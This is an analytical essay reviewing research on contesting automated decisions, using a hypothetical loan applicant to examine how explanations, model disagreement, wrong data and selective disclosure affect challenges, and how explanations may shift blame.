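In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as a principle of AI ethics and invited comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 of the responses, which came from companies, universities, community groups and public bodies. Most respondents expected a challenge to work much as it does for human decisions. The person learns that a decision has been made about her and that she can challenge it. She gets an explanation, which helps her judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. She then asks for a review and receives a new decision, which she may be able to challenge in turn. The respondents said little about what the explanation should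 contain.

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) describes a similar process but adds an exchange of arguments before the result. He separates explanation, which covers the facts behind a decision, from justification, which appeals to laws, policies or principles. A bank might explain that an applicant's debts were too high relative to her income, and justify its debt limit as protection against loans that people can't afford. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, or dispute the justification by arguing, for instance, that a fair-lending principle should override the limit. Diakopoulos calls this process idealised, because an institution may decline to argue.

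*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to a decision can fail: the person doesn't know the reasons, knows them but can't check them, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no clear standards, or wins but sees nothing corrected. Explanations mainly address the first problem. Mara may understand that her income was too low and still have no way to find out whether that was a mistake.

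### Comparing an explanation with intuition

An explanation describes a decision, but Mara wants to know whether the decision was right. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge this from the explanation by intuition. If the lender's formula added points for debt, Mara wouldn't need statistics to suspect a mistake.

Intuition works well in obvious cases like this one, but institutions value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected. Suppose a model lowers the scores of applicants who type their names in capital letters. Mara can understand this rule completely and still not know whether it reflects a real pattern or an accident in the data. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, neither obviously right nor obviously wrong "but simply strange". To judge them, Selbst and Barocas would examine how the developer built and tested the model.

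In the remaining cases, people have a clear and correct intuition, but an explanation may still prove less than it seems to.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims. A lender aims to lend to people who will repay, so its decision about Mara is normatively correct if she gets the loan and would repay it, or is refused and would not have repaid.

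Nobody knows whether Mara will repay when she applies, so the lender has to take some risk. Suppose it lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its decision is epistemically correct if it applies that threshold to the real chance of repayment among people with Mara's true income, job length and debt. The lender actually relies on the model's estimate of that chance and on the facts in its file, and either can be wrong.

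Suppose the model gives Mara an 80% chance of repaying, but 93% of people with her true facts would repay. The refusal is then epistemically incorrect, though it might still be normatively correct by luck, since Mara could be one of the 7% who would default. If the real figure is 80%, the refusal is epistemically correct, even though four out of five people in her position would have repaid. An institution can therefore follow its policy perfectly and still refuse many people it aims to lend to.

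Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to Mara. They rank all four kinds by how strongly each supports overturning her refusal.

| Level | What it would mean for Mara | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true facts met its threshold | Disagreement between equally good models, or wrong data |
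| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone very similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the chance of repayment for her or someone very similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

### Why a strange explanation proves so little

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the common intuitions that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer and that asking for more money shouldn't help. The researchers had let the tree grow until it overfitted its data. It was right 68% of the time, while accepting everyone would have been right about 70%.

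Their first theorem covers conflicts of this kind. Suppose two very similar applicants deserve the same decision, but the model accepts one and refuses the other. The model must be wrong about one of them. The theorem doesn't establish which, so the mistake may be the acceptance.

An explanation can expose a real fault in a model without showing that the decision was wrong. In a hypothetical example, each applicant for a loan is described by a single number between 0 and 1, which is their chance of repaying. The lender should accept everyone at 0.5 or above, but its model accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.20, and she learns that it would have accepted her at 0.26. This reveals a fault, because applicants at 0.20 and 0.26 deserve the same decision, but the lender should refuse them both, so it was right to refuse her.

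LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for more improved the chance of approval. If borrowing more never improves the chance of repayment, and LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong about someone's chance of repaying. But a wrong estimate needn't lead to a wrong decision. If the model puts Mara's chance of repaying at 80% and the real figure is 85%, a lender that requires 90% should refuse her either way.

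An anchor can conflict with the belief that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision. Mara might believe that anyone without debts should get a loan. The anchor for her refusal shows that the model turns down almost everyone who earns €40,000 or less and has spent two years or less in their job. If her belief is correct, the model wrongly refuses some debt-free people in this group. But Mara owes €20,000, so her belief doesn't cover her own case. If she did meet a sufficient condition for a loan, refusing her would be wrong by definition. But she would have to prove that the condition was sufficient, and the anchor couldn't help her prove it.

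These results assume that the intuitions are correct, which favours the explanations, but people's rules of thumb often fail. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings, so a model may be right to score very high earners lower.

They call an error somewhere nearby a very weak signal, because most models make some errors. That seems too dismissive of the first theorem. The German applicant knows that either the refusal or one other specific decision is wrong, which is a good reason to ask the lender which decision it stands by. But the lender can concede the other decision without consequence, because nobody actually applied for 1,382.

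### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a group of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. For example, a formula that awarded 5 points for income and 3 for each year in the job might predict defaults as well as the lender's own. It would give Mara 20 + 6 − 6 = 20, enough for the loan.

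Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models and 35 of them accept Mara. Either those 35 are wrong or the other 65 are, depending on whether accepting her is epistemically correct, so at least 35 models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that her refusal has at least about a 35% chance of being epistemically incorrect. The figure is approximate because, of another 100 models, perhaps 26 to 44 might accept her.

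The theorem gives a minimum for how often models chosen at random would misjudge Mara. Calculating the chance that her own refusal was wrong requires also assuming that each of the 100 models is equally likely to be right about her. With 35 acceptances, both figures are 35%. But suppose 90 of the models accepted her and the lender happened to use one of the other 10. The theorem's minimum would then be only 10%, while the chance that her refusal was wrong, under the added assumption, would be 90%. The theorem's minimum can never exceed 50%, so the theorem alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right.

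The lender could reply that 65 models still refuse her, and Freiesleben and colleagues don't say what share of models must disagree before it should change its decision. It could also have a good reason to prefer its own model, in which case the models would no longer have an equal claim. Without such a reason, the lender has to defend a refusal that an equally accurate model would have reversed. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability".

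Agreement between models doesn't prove that a refusal is right, either. The theorem assumes that the facts about Mara are correct. If all 100 models use the same false figure from her file, they might all refuse her.

How often models disagree about individuals depends on the setting. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built scoring formulas that were about equally accurate but weighted the facts differently. These formulas agreed about individuals much more often than they would in the mathematical worst case. They were all simple, however, and an adverse fact could never lower the risk score. A wider range of models might have disagreed more.

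Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk level that any of the equally good models assigns. A lender that did the same would accept Mara if even one of its 100 models did, but it would probably make more bad loans.

Disagreement between models matters less if a person makes the final decision and ignores small differences in scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether such differences affect people's decisions.

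### Wrong data and what-if access

Suppose the lender's file records a debt of €20,000 that Mara has already repaid. With the debt removed, she would score 16 + 4 − 0 = 20, and the lender would accept her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal is epistemically incorrect if the model makes epistemically correct decisions when its data are right, the person can prove that the recorded facts about her are wrong, and the correct facts would reverse the result. The first condition is a strong assumption, and the tests of equally good models give reason to doubt it. But a lender could reject it only by admitting that its own model is unreliable, so Mara can rely on it when she argues with the lender.

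She needs to see her file and to have what-if access, meaning she can submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. She can then find out whether an error affects the decision. Under the formula with an extra 2-point penalty for people with low incomes and little time in the job, removing the debt would raise her score only to 18, so correcting the error wouldn't get her the loan.

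A counterfactual chosen by the lender may not reveal such an error, as Mara's missing second job showed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* recommends instead asking people to confirm that their files are correct, which would be easier and more reliable.

What-if access can also reveal what an institution would prefer not to mention. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old woman whom an automated hiring system rejects with a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, above the required 0.60. An employer choosing which counterfactual to show her would have little reason to pick this one. The result doesn't prove discrimination, but the employer now has to explain why the year matters.

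Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases in which they had at least some evidence about how the system behaved. They succeeded in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Where they had evidence, the quality of the institution's explanation made almost no difference.

These figures only weakly support what-if access. Only 11 finished cases lacked evidence, one researcher classified all the cases, and lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having some evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. This would tend to put stronger cases in the more successful group. Stewart accepts that the figures can't show that access to evidence causes success.

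### Facts the model never considered

A file can be accurate and still leave out something important. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at the student's drafts and notes, but a model uses only the inputs its developer chose. Freiesleben and colleagues call additional facts "overruling evidence" if considering them would change the epistemically correct decision. For example, Mara might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. If her recorded facts give her an 80% chance of repaying and the contract raises this to 95%, the lender should accept her by its own threshold.

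They base this on the philosophical principle that people should form their beliefs using all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that an ideal model with more facts makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than an ideal model with fewer. But the proof works only for a threshold of 50%, and most lenders would demand more certainty.

When a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, extra facts can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 100 applicants look identical and 92 of them would repay. The lender accepts them all and makes 8 mistakes. It then learns a fact that divides them into 50 people with a 96% chance of repaying and 50 with an 88% chance. It now makes 46 mistakes, because it accepts the first group, 2 of whom default, and refuses the second, 44 of whom would have repaid.

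The lender is still better off. A threshold of 90% implies that one default costs it as much as losing nine good customers. Its mistakes used to cost as much as losing 8 × 9 = 72 good customers, and now cost as much as losing 2 × 9 + 44 = 62. More evidence therefore improves decisions when judged by the lender's costs, but the 44 people refused loans they would have repaid may not see it as an improvement.

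Overruling evidence is also hard to use. The lender has no model that includes Mara's contract, so she has to persuade someone that it matters enough, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the result to be a negotiation. The lender also has to allow for applicants mostly volunteering facts that help them. Some facts don't exist yet when a person applies. For example, someone with poor prospects might later win the lottery and repay the loan.

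### Enough evidence to start a review

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as giving decision subjects information that supports a demand to revoke the decision. This standard is lower, because the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

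By that standard, the German applicant's strange counterfactual might well be enough, even though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. An ordinary counterfactual can also show someone which facts to bring to a review. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diagnosis is relevant, though not that the prediction is wrong. To use it, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and many patients wouldn't.

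A counterfactual can be more useful for contesting discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed an applicant had he been white, with everything else the same, that may be enough by itself to contest the rejection, according to the paper. How well race predicts job performance is irrelevant, because the employer isn't allowed to use race. Freiesleben and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they concern whether a prediction is correct, not whether its basis is permissible.

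Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Two such characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. Recourse methods leave out most of these combinations because people can't change their race or age. The paper therefore recommends letting decision subjects choose several queries themselves, much as Stewart does.

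### Disputing the rule

Holding the lender to its own standards gives Mara a strong position, because the lender can't reject her premises without rejecting its own policy. But it also prevents her from questioning that policy. If people with little time in their jobs default more often, the lender may be epistemically correct to refuse the woman who has just returned to work after caring for her children. The same would be true of John-Mathews's sexist lender if gender helped to predict repayment. An applicant also can't object to the 90% threshold, although it determines how many good borrowers the lender turns away.

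Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they set these aside because research on fairness already covers them. They also assume that the lender wants to accept everyone likely to repay. A lender that earns most from late fees might not, and evidence that Mara pays on time would then be less persuasive.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* allows challenges to an individual decision based on a forbidden characteristic, but treats whether an institution should use a model at all as a separate question of justification. It separates the two because judging a model's effects on a whole population requires different information, and often more expertise, than judging one decision. It contrasts its definition with a broader one from Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability also protects people against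 illegitimate and unjust decision-making.

Many of the Australian respondents wanted a broad definition as well. Some thought people should be able to challenge an algorithm's design, training data and decision rules, although several doubted that individuals could do this without help. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that challenges lead to changes in the rules, and that a public register list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting amendments. Under such a system, a returning parent could argue that time in the job should count for less, and a successful argument would help later applicants too.

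People often dispute more than the decision made about them. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real challenges to AI systems and found that many began with a single harmful decision and grew into challenges to the system's design or the institution's conduct. In the Netherlands, for example, people objected that an algorithm for childcare benefits treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so their sample probably contains few of the small disputes that end with a corrected file.

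One of their cases concerns a formula that Idaho used to set budgets for people receiving Medicaid, the public health programme. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, which prevented the claimants from examining its logic. They argued instead that they had never had a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts to their budgets, which didn't require them to show how the formula had gone wrong. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. When Pi and colleagues wrote, the dispute had lasted fourteen years and the state had still not fully carried out the order.

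## How can explanations strengthen the institutions that give them?

Idaho protected its formula by refusing to reveal it. An institution can also protect a decision by explaining it selectively. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out most of a large model, so the institution has to choose what to include. Many different explanations would be accurate, and the person who receives one can't see the ones the institution rejected. If the institution's interests differ from hers, it can choose the explanation that serves its own interests without stating anything false.

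Power here means an institution's ability to shape what someone believes about a decision, and therefore what they do about it, when they can't check what the institution left out of its explanation. This is narrower than Lazar's definition. Mara's lender can refuse her with or without an explanation, but giving one also lets it influence whether she looks for better-paid work, checks her file, complains or gives up.

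### Two accurate lists of reasons

Even with a three-input formula, the lender can choose which applicants to compare Mara with when it explains its decision. The earlier feature attribution compared her with the average applicant, but the lender could instead use applicants who barely passed. Suppose they typically earn €35,000, have spent 5 years in their jobs and owe €10,000, which gives them 14 + 10 − 3 = 21 points.

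| Input | Mara's points | Average applicant | Mara's gap | Applicants who barely passed | Mara's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 20 | −4 | 14 | +2 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | −1 | 10 | −6 |
| Debt | −6 | −6 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | −5 | 21 | −7 |

If the lender compares Mara with the average applicant, her main weakness is her income. If it compares her with people who barely passed, her income is an advantage, and her main weakness is her length of employment, followed by her debt. So the lender could list its principal reasons as income and length of employment, or as length of employment and debt.

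US credit rules allow either comparison. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lets lenders compare an applicant with those "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", with all applicants, or by any method that gives substantially similar results. It also forbids them to leave out a principal reason, but whether income is a principal reason for Mara's refusal depends on the comparison. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so Mara might receive either list without learning that the other was possible.

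The choice of list matters if the lender's file omits her second job. A list that begins with income might lead her to check the income the lender recorded, while a list of job length and debt gives her no reason to. A lender with careless records would therefore benefit from the second list. A lender that didn't want to justify giving job length so much weight would benefit from the first, because it makes that factor look minor.

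### Three tensions in partial explanations

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual and principal-reason explanations share the same problem, because both highlight a few inputs and withhold the rest. The assumptions behind their advice to applicants, such as that a raise and a new job are equivalent, are often wrong because the lender knows so little about the applicant's life. Attempts to make the advice more useful create other tensions.

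Tailored advice requires personal data. To judge whether Mara should change jobs or wait, the lender would need to know whether she is ill, has a new baby or is saving to go back to university. It could ask her or gather clues from social media. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would be intruding on her private life to respect her choices. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that information belongs to the setting in which people share it. If lenders looked at applicants' friendships, people might drop or hide friends to improve their credit. But without such information, the lender has to guess what is good for Mara.

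Barocas and colleagues point out that people give lawyers very private information and follow advice they don't fully understand, and that hardly anyone thinks this reduces their autonomy. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender doesn't. They suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

Partial disclosure also lets the lender decide what result Mara should aim for. Suppose it charges 12% interest for scores of at least 20 and 7% for scores of at least 26. Mara will score 20 if she stays in her job for 3 more years, and 26 if she also clears her debt in that time. On a €10,000 loan repaid monthly over five years, she would pay about €3,350 in interest at the higher rate and €1,880 at the lower one. If the lender mentions only the 3 years, its advice is correct, but it stands to earn about €1,470 more from her, and she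 may not realise that a cheaper loan exists. The lender could instead let her choose a target rate, or aim for the one it thinks is best for her, but Barocas and colleagues point out that no standard requires it to do either.

Fuller disclosure would reduce this discretion. The lender could offer many counterfactuals, or an interactive tool like Credit Karma's credit score simulator, but each answer would reveal more of the formula. If Mara's lender gave exact scores, she could work out the whole formula from her own score and three others, each with a different input changed. A larger model would take many more scores, but Barocas and colleagues think firms worried about copying and gaming are unlikely to let applicants explore freely.

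Some of that secrecy protects other people. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe a card company whose fraudsters learn how to avoid detection from its detailed explanations of suspicious payments. An honest lender may therefore withhold the same information as a self-serving one, and an applicant can't easily tell them apart.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

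The lender's discretion would matter less if the lender and Mara wanted the same thing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone shares a goal, from adversarial settings, where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. A company that develops a skin cancer detector with doctors wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible, but a bank that expects an applicant to use its explanation as evidence of discrimination would prefer one that she can't contest.

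A loan refusal can be partly cooperative, although Bordt and colleagues treat it as adversarial. If Mara would repay a loan, both she and the lender benefit when she learns how to qualify. Their interests conflict over whether the refusal was a mistake and over the interest rate. The lender might therefore give her good advice about her next application but little help in challenging this refusal.

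In an adversarial setting, four choices allow whoever builds the system to influence its explanations:

- the explanation method, such as LIME or SHAP
- the settings of that method, such as how LIME weights similar cases
- the model, because equally accurate models can draw the line between acceptance and refusal in different places
- the reference data, meaning the people with whom some methods compare the person

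To show the effect of the first choice, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They used four methods to divide the prediction for one person among 12 inputs. A version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains. For other people, different methods sometimes produced similar results.

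The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, as in the example of Mara's debt. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but they think it supports their argument, because if a complex model has no uniquely correct attribution, nobody can show that a bank picked the wrong one.

The other choices can have large effects too. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that were right 76% and 74% of the time. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, comparing someone with their own group instead of with everyone shifted almost the whole attribution from one input to another. The lender's two lists of reasons for Mara also differ because they use different comparison groups.

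Counterfactuals can also differ when the model stays the same. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several counterfactual programs on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only their other investments. A third changed all 14 facts, including the applicant's sex.

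An explanation can be plausible even when the model has learned nothing. In another of Bordt and colleagues' tests, one cancer classifier was right 96% of the time, and another, trained on random labels, was right only 36% of the time. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can have difficulty detecting this.

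### Harm without bad intentions

These results show what a self-interested institution could do, but evidence about how companies choose explanations suggests habit more than strategy. A 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Goethals and colleagues, found that most developers chose between explanations using arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether US lenders used either of the comparisons in the official guidance. Neither source shows that lenders pick explanations to mislead applicants.

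But an arbitrary choice doesn't protect applicants either. Whatever their motives, a developer who prefers to compare Mara with barely successful applicants will send her the list that omits income. If the company then keeps whichever explanation draws the fewest complaints, as John-Mathews fears, it could end up with a self-serving one without anyone intending it.

Explanations can also increase people's respect for a system in ways that its designers didn't expect. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) describe a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One justified its moves in ordinary language, one described them without justifying them, and one displayed only numbers. The numbers were the robot's real estimates of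 how good each possible move was, but they had no labels and didn't show why one move was better than another.

Participants with a background in AI understood this last robot least, yet judged it more intelligent. Many also expected to use the numbers later, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Ehsan and Riedl hadn't anticipated either reaction. They call such effects "explainability pitfalls", to distinguish them from "dark patterns", which are designs intended to trick people. But someone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it.

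The participants were watching fictional robots and had nothing at stake. Someone who has just lost a benefit may, like Kizilcec's disappointed students, be less impressed by a page of figures. Still, a lender that sends applicants unexplained SHAP values in good faith could gain authority it hasn't earned, and if applicants then ask fewer questions, it may see no reason to investigate.

### Would Mara be better off with no explanation?

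Martens and colleagues warn that a poor explanation could do more harm than an unexplained prediction. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that in some cases a right to explanation could do people more harm than good. The fair way to test these claims is to compare how Mara fares with an explanation and without one, since almost any letter looks inadequate next to complete knowledge of the model.

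A duty to explain reduces a lender's discretion in one respect, because the lender must reveal at least something true. But explaining also increases the lender's influence, because Mara may act on what the lender tells her, whereas silence would give her nothing to act on.

Suppose again that the lender's file omits her second job, and that the lender gives her job length and debt as its reasons. She may wait 3 years for a loan she already qualifies for. If the lender had given no reasons, she might have asked for some, or asked to see her file. But if her file is accurate, the same reasons help her, because 3 more years in the job would get her the loan and without the reasons she would have had to guess. Whether she is better off with the reasons depends on whether the lender made a mistake, which she doesn't know when she reads them.

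Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study this comparison mathematically. They count a person's response to an explanation as harmful if, after the cost of the change, she is worse off than if she had changed nothing. Their main example is car insurance. Suppose a driver is shown a simplified version of an insurer's model, in which a tracking device would cut her yearly premium from €1,000 to €700. The device costs €200 a year, so she expects to save €100 and installs it. But the real model lowers her premium only to €900, so acting on the explanation leaves her €100 worse off.

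Let g be the insurer's real model, f the simplified version that it shows her, x₀ her present circumstances and x any change that would really lower her premium. Vo and colleagues prove that the simplified model can be safe for people whatever their costs only if

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

The explanation must never predict a larger saving than the real model would give. Here it predicted €300, but the real saving was €100, so anyone whose costs fall between those figures could lose money. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this condition.

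The insurer could instead recommend a specific change and state the exact premium that would follow. The driver would see that the device costs €200 and saves only €100, and would decline. Vo and colleagues show that recommendations of this kind, which include counterfactuals, never leave people worse off than staying as they are. The result assumes that people either follow the recommendation exactly or do nothing. Mara did neither when she changed jobs to reach the lender's income target, because the move also reset her years in the job.

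The result also sets a low standard. If Mara follows the advice to stay 3 more years and gets a loan at 12%, she may well be better off than with no loan and no advice, but the lender has still steered her away from the 7% loan. An explanation can therefore both help the person who receives it and strengthen the institution. Critics can object to how the lender chose its advice without showing that Mara would have been better off with silence.

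John-Mathews's experiment gives some evidence that giving no explanation can be better than giving counterfactuals for challenging a decision, but no evidence that it is better than giving a Shapley chart. The experiment therefore supports objections to particular kinds of explanation more than it supports withholding explanations in general.

### What could limit the institution's choice?

A regulator could prescribe one method for all lenders, even if it isn't the only correct one. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures because manipulation is so hard to detect afterwards. If every lender had to compare refused applicants with those who barely passed, Mara's lender couldn't choose the comparison after looking at her file. Barocas and colleagues make the weaker demand that institutions disclose how they generate their explanations. Mara would then know that income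 was missing from her list because successful applicants earn little, and that the lender could still have her income wrong.

Prescribing a method of explanation would still let the lender choose the model and the data, both of which affect the explanation. A single method may also serve one aim at the expense of another. Comparing Mara with applicants who barely succeeded draws attention to what separates her from a loan, but it hides the error in her recorded income. If every lender had to use this comparison, it would hide such errors from everyone in her position.

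Readable models leave less room for selection. If Mara had the formula and the score required for each interest rate, she could work out for herself how to get the 7% loan. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to such models, though they knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. Vo and colleagues object that full disclosure may push institutions towards less accurate models, and that competitors could copy an insurer's pricing without paying to develop it. Rudin's evidence weakens the first objection for orderly data such as loan files. The second is harder to answer, because competitors could also read any formula shown to Mara.

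Another possibility is to let outsiders test the system. Bordt and colleagues think this makes explanations redundant. To check whether a bank's explanations match its decisions, an examiner has to be able to submit cases and see the results. But an examiner who can do that can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing how the system treats men and women. Because she chooses which cases to submit, she doesn't depend on what the bank chooses to reveal.

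This is a good argument for checking a system as a whole, but it doesn't make explanations redundant for the people subject to the system's decisions. An examiner could run thousands of test cases through the lender's model without discovering that Mara's file omits her second job, because the error isn't in the model. Testing also takes money and expertise. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even with the source code and training data, examining a system built by a large team might be impossible in practice.

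Long-term relationships can encourage honesty even without a regulator. As Bordt and colleagues explain, people come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly hold up, and an expert who expects to deal with them again has a reason not to mislead them. This works only if people can test the explanations and the relationship lasts. A loan officer who works with a system every day may meet both conditions, but Mara may not, because she may apply to this lender only once.

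But the lender deals with thousands of applicants, who could compare their letters through a consumer group or a newspaper. That gives it some reason to avoid statements that people can prove false. An applicant who earns the extra €15,000, changes nothing else and is refused again has clear evidence against the lender. Selective advice is much safer for the lender. If Mara waits 3 years and gets her loan at 12%, the advice will have proved true, and she will have no reason to ask about 7%.

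## Do explanations shift responsibility onto the people affected?

When Mara changed jobs to reach the lender's income target, the lender refused her again because her years in the job had fallen to zero. She might blame the lender for not warning her. The lender could answer that its advice was accurate and that she had changed something else as well, a defence it would not have had if it had never explained the first refusal.

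Responsibility can mean blame for something that has happened, or a duty to make sure things go right. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which summarises psychological theories of blame, notes that someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being blameworthy. Mara's move helped cause her second refusal, but she couldn't have known it would. An explanation could shift either kind of responsibility onto her, by making her look at fault or by leaving her to find the lender's mistakes.

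### How explanations might shift blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can draw blame away from developers, which they define to include companies and their executives, and that some of it may go to the system itself. They adopt the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons someone acted on, so a system that appears to give its reasons may look like something people can blame. An explanation may also make a system seem more capable or its decisions seem intentional, and psychologists have linked both impressions to blame. An applicant who reads "our system declined you because your income is too low" may resent the system and forget the people who decided how much income should count.

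People may also blame the decision subject. According to one account of human control, people remain responsible for an automated system only if it responds to their moral reasons and someone understands its abilities and effects. Explanations are supposed to give decision subjects this understanding, and counterfactuals also give them a course of action, so Mara may seem to have some control over the result. Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly false, because an explanation may misdescribe the model or recommend something the person can't do.

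Other people may still judge her by it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes the psychologist Bernard Weiner's model, in which people's reactions to an outcome depend on how controllable it seems. A meta-analysis supports this. If Mara's family believe the lender told her how to get the loan, they may have less sympathy when she doesn't get it.

Lima and colleagues then argue that developers can exploit both impressions. A developer can distance itself from the result of a decision by emphasising the system's role, a tactic known as "agency laundering", or it can emphasise what the applicant could have done differently. It can also offer explanations voluntarily to make stricter regulation seem unnecessary.

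The law could still make developers pay for harm, even if the public blamed someone else. Lima and colleagues reply that public opinion influences how governments regulate technology, and that laws which ignore it may provoke a backlash. Their argument is plausible for new legislation but less so for individual cases, since a court can find a lender liable without the public's agreement.

The paper contains no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence it cites shows that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems provide explanations, so its claims about the added effect of explanations are predictions. Lima and colleagues accept that explainable systems are necessary for using algorithms responsibly, and that developers aren't always the only ones at fault. An institution may misuse a system in ways its developer couldn't foresee, and decision subjects may abuse the explanations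 they receive.

### What experiments on blame have found

A year later, three of the same researchers (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested whether explanations change whom people blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* reports three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job as a software developer. Some got no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. All of them then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

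The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, concerned a hospital whose AI system classified an emergency patient as non-critical. After waiting eight hours, the patient either received medication or died. Some explanations in the last experiment cited the patient's race, which doctors can legally consider in some decisions about kidney disease. The table shows the combined results.

| Who might deserve blame | Effect of an ordinary explanation | Effect of a discriminatory explanation | Effect of the patient's death |
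|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | None | Almost none | Smaller increase |
| Developer | None | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Company or hospital using the system | None | Smaller increase | Largest increase |
| Rejected applicant or patient | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Ordinary explanations didn't make people blame the system more, contrary to the 2022 paper's prediction. They also didn't direct blame towards the developer or the institution, which supporters of explanation had hoped they would do. The experiments used one-sentence explanations and asked people to judge someone else's case, so a detailed letter to a real applicant might have a different effect. The first experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably, but the two larger ones gave similar results.

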